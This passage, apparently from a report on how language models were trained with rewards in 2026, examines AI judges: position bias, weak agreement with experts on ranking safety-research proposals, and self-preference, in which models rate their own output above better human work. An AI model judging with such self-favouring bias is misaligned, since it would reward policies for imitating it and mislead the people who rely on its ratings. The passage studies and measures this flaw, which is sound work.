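An AI judge can be wrong even when no policy is exploiting it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the smallest of three judge models agreed with people on summaries only about 63% of the time. On more than half of the pairs, it picked the same position again after the researchers swapped the two answers. Shuffling the order, as DeepSeek did, cancels out much of this bias but doesn't make a weak judge any better at recognizing quality.

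Larger models have overcome much of this weakness on simple comparisons, but they still struggle to judge harder work. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, so general progress in models has not yet fixed the problem.

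AI labels are cheap enough that developers can collect more of them to make up for a judge's random mistakes. As with human labelers, extra labels don't help if the judge consistently rates something higher than experts would.

Preferring one's own writing is one such consistent mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand. The models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that bias would reward a policy for sounding more like the judge and mark down human answers the policy could have learned from.

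The preference data for Tülu 3 may contain this bias, because GPT-4o judged answers from a pool of models that included GPT-4o. The similar results with Llama judges suggest that the bias had little effect on the test scores. In DeepSeek's helpfulness data, the same model seems to have written and judged the answers, so self-preference could not favour one side of a pair. But neither answer was likely to be much better than the model could already write.

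People need to find these problems, because a second AI judge may have the same preferences as the first. This is a good use of experts' time, since a few hundred careful judgments can show whether millions of automatic ones are reliable.

### The mix of rewards in 2026

Developers who describe their methods now usually combine several of these signals, depending on the task. Training for Rufus-Air, the Beam model and Grok 4.20 used a reward model or a language-model judge. Mellum2 is an exception, because its reinforcement learning used only prompts whose answers a program could check.

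The largest companies rarely publish how much weight they give each signal, so the open recipes are better evidence of which methods work than of how much of the training at OpenAI or Google uses each one.

Mathematics, programming and other tasks with definite results have largely moved to verifiable rewards. Rubrics are becoming the standard for some professional work, such as medical and legal questions, where experts can write down much of what a good answer needs. Human preference remains the main standard for creative writing, humour, tone, personal advice and everyday conversation, even where an AI judge supplies the labels. It also matters in tasks that a program can check. A test can confirm that code runs, but the programmer who maintains it may prefer a different version.
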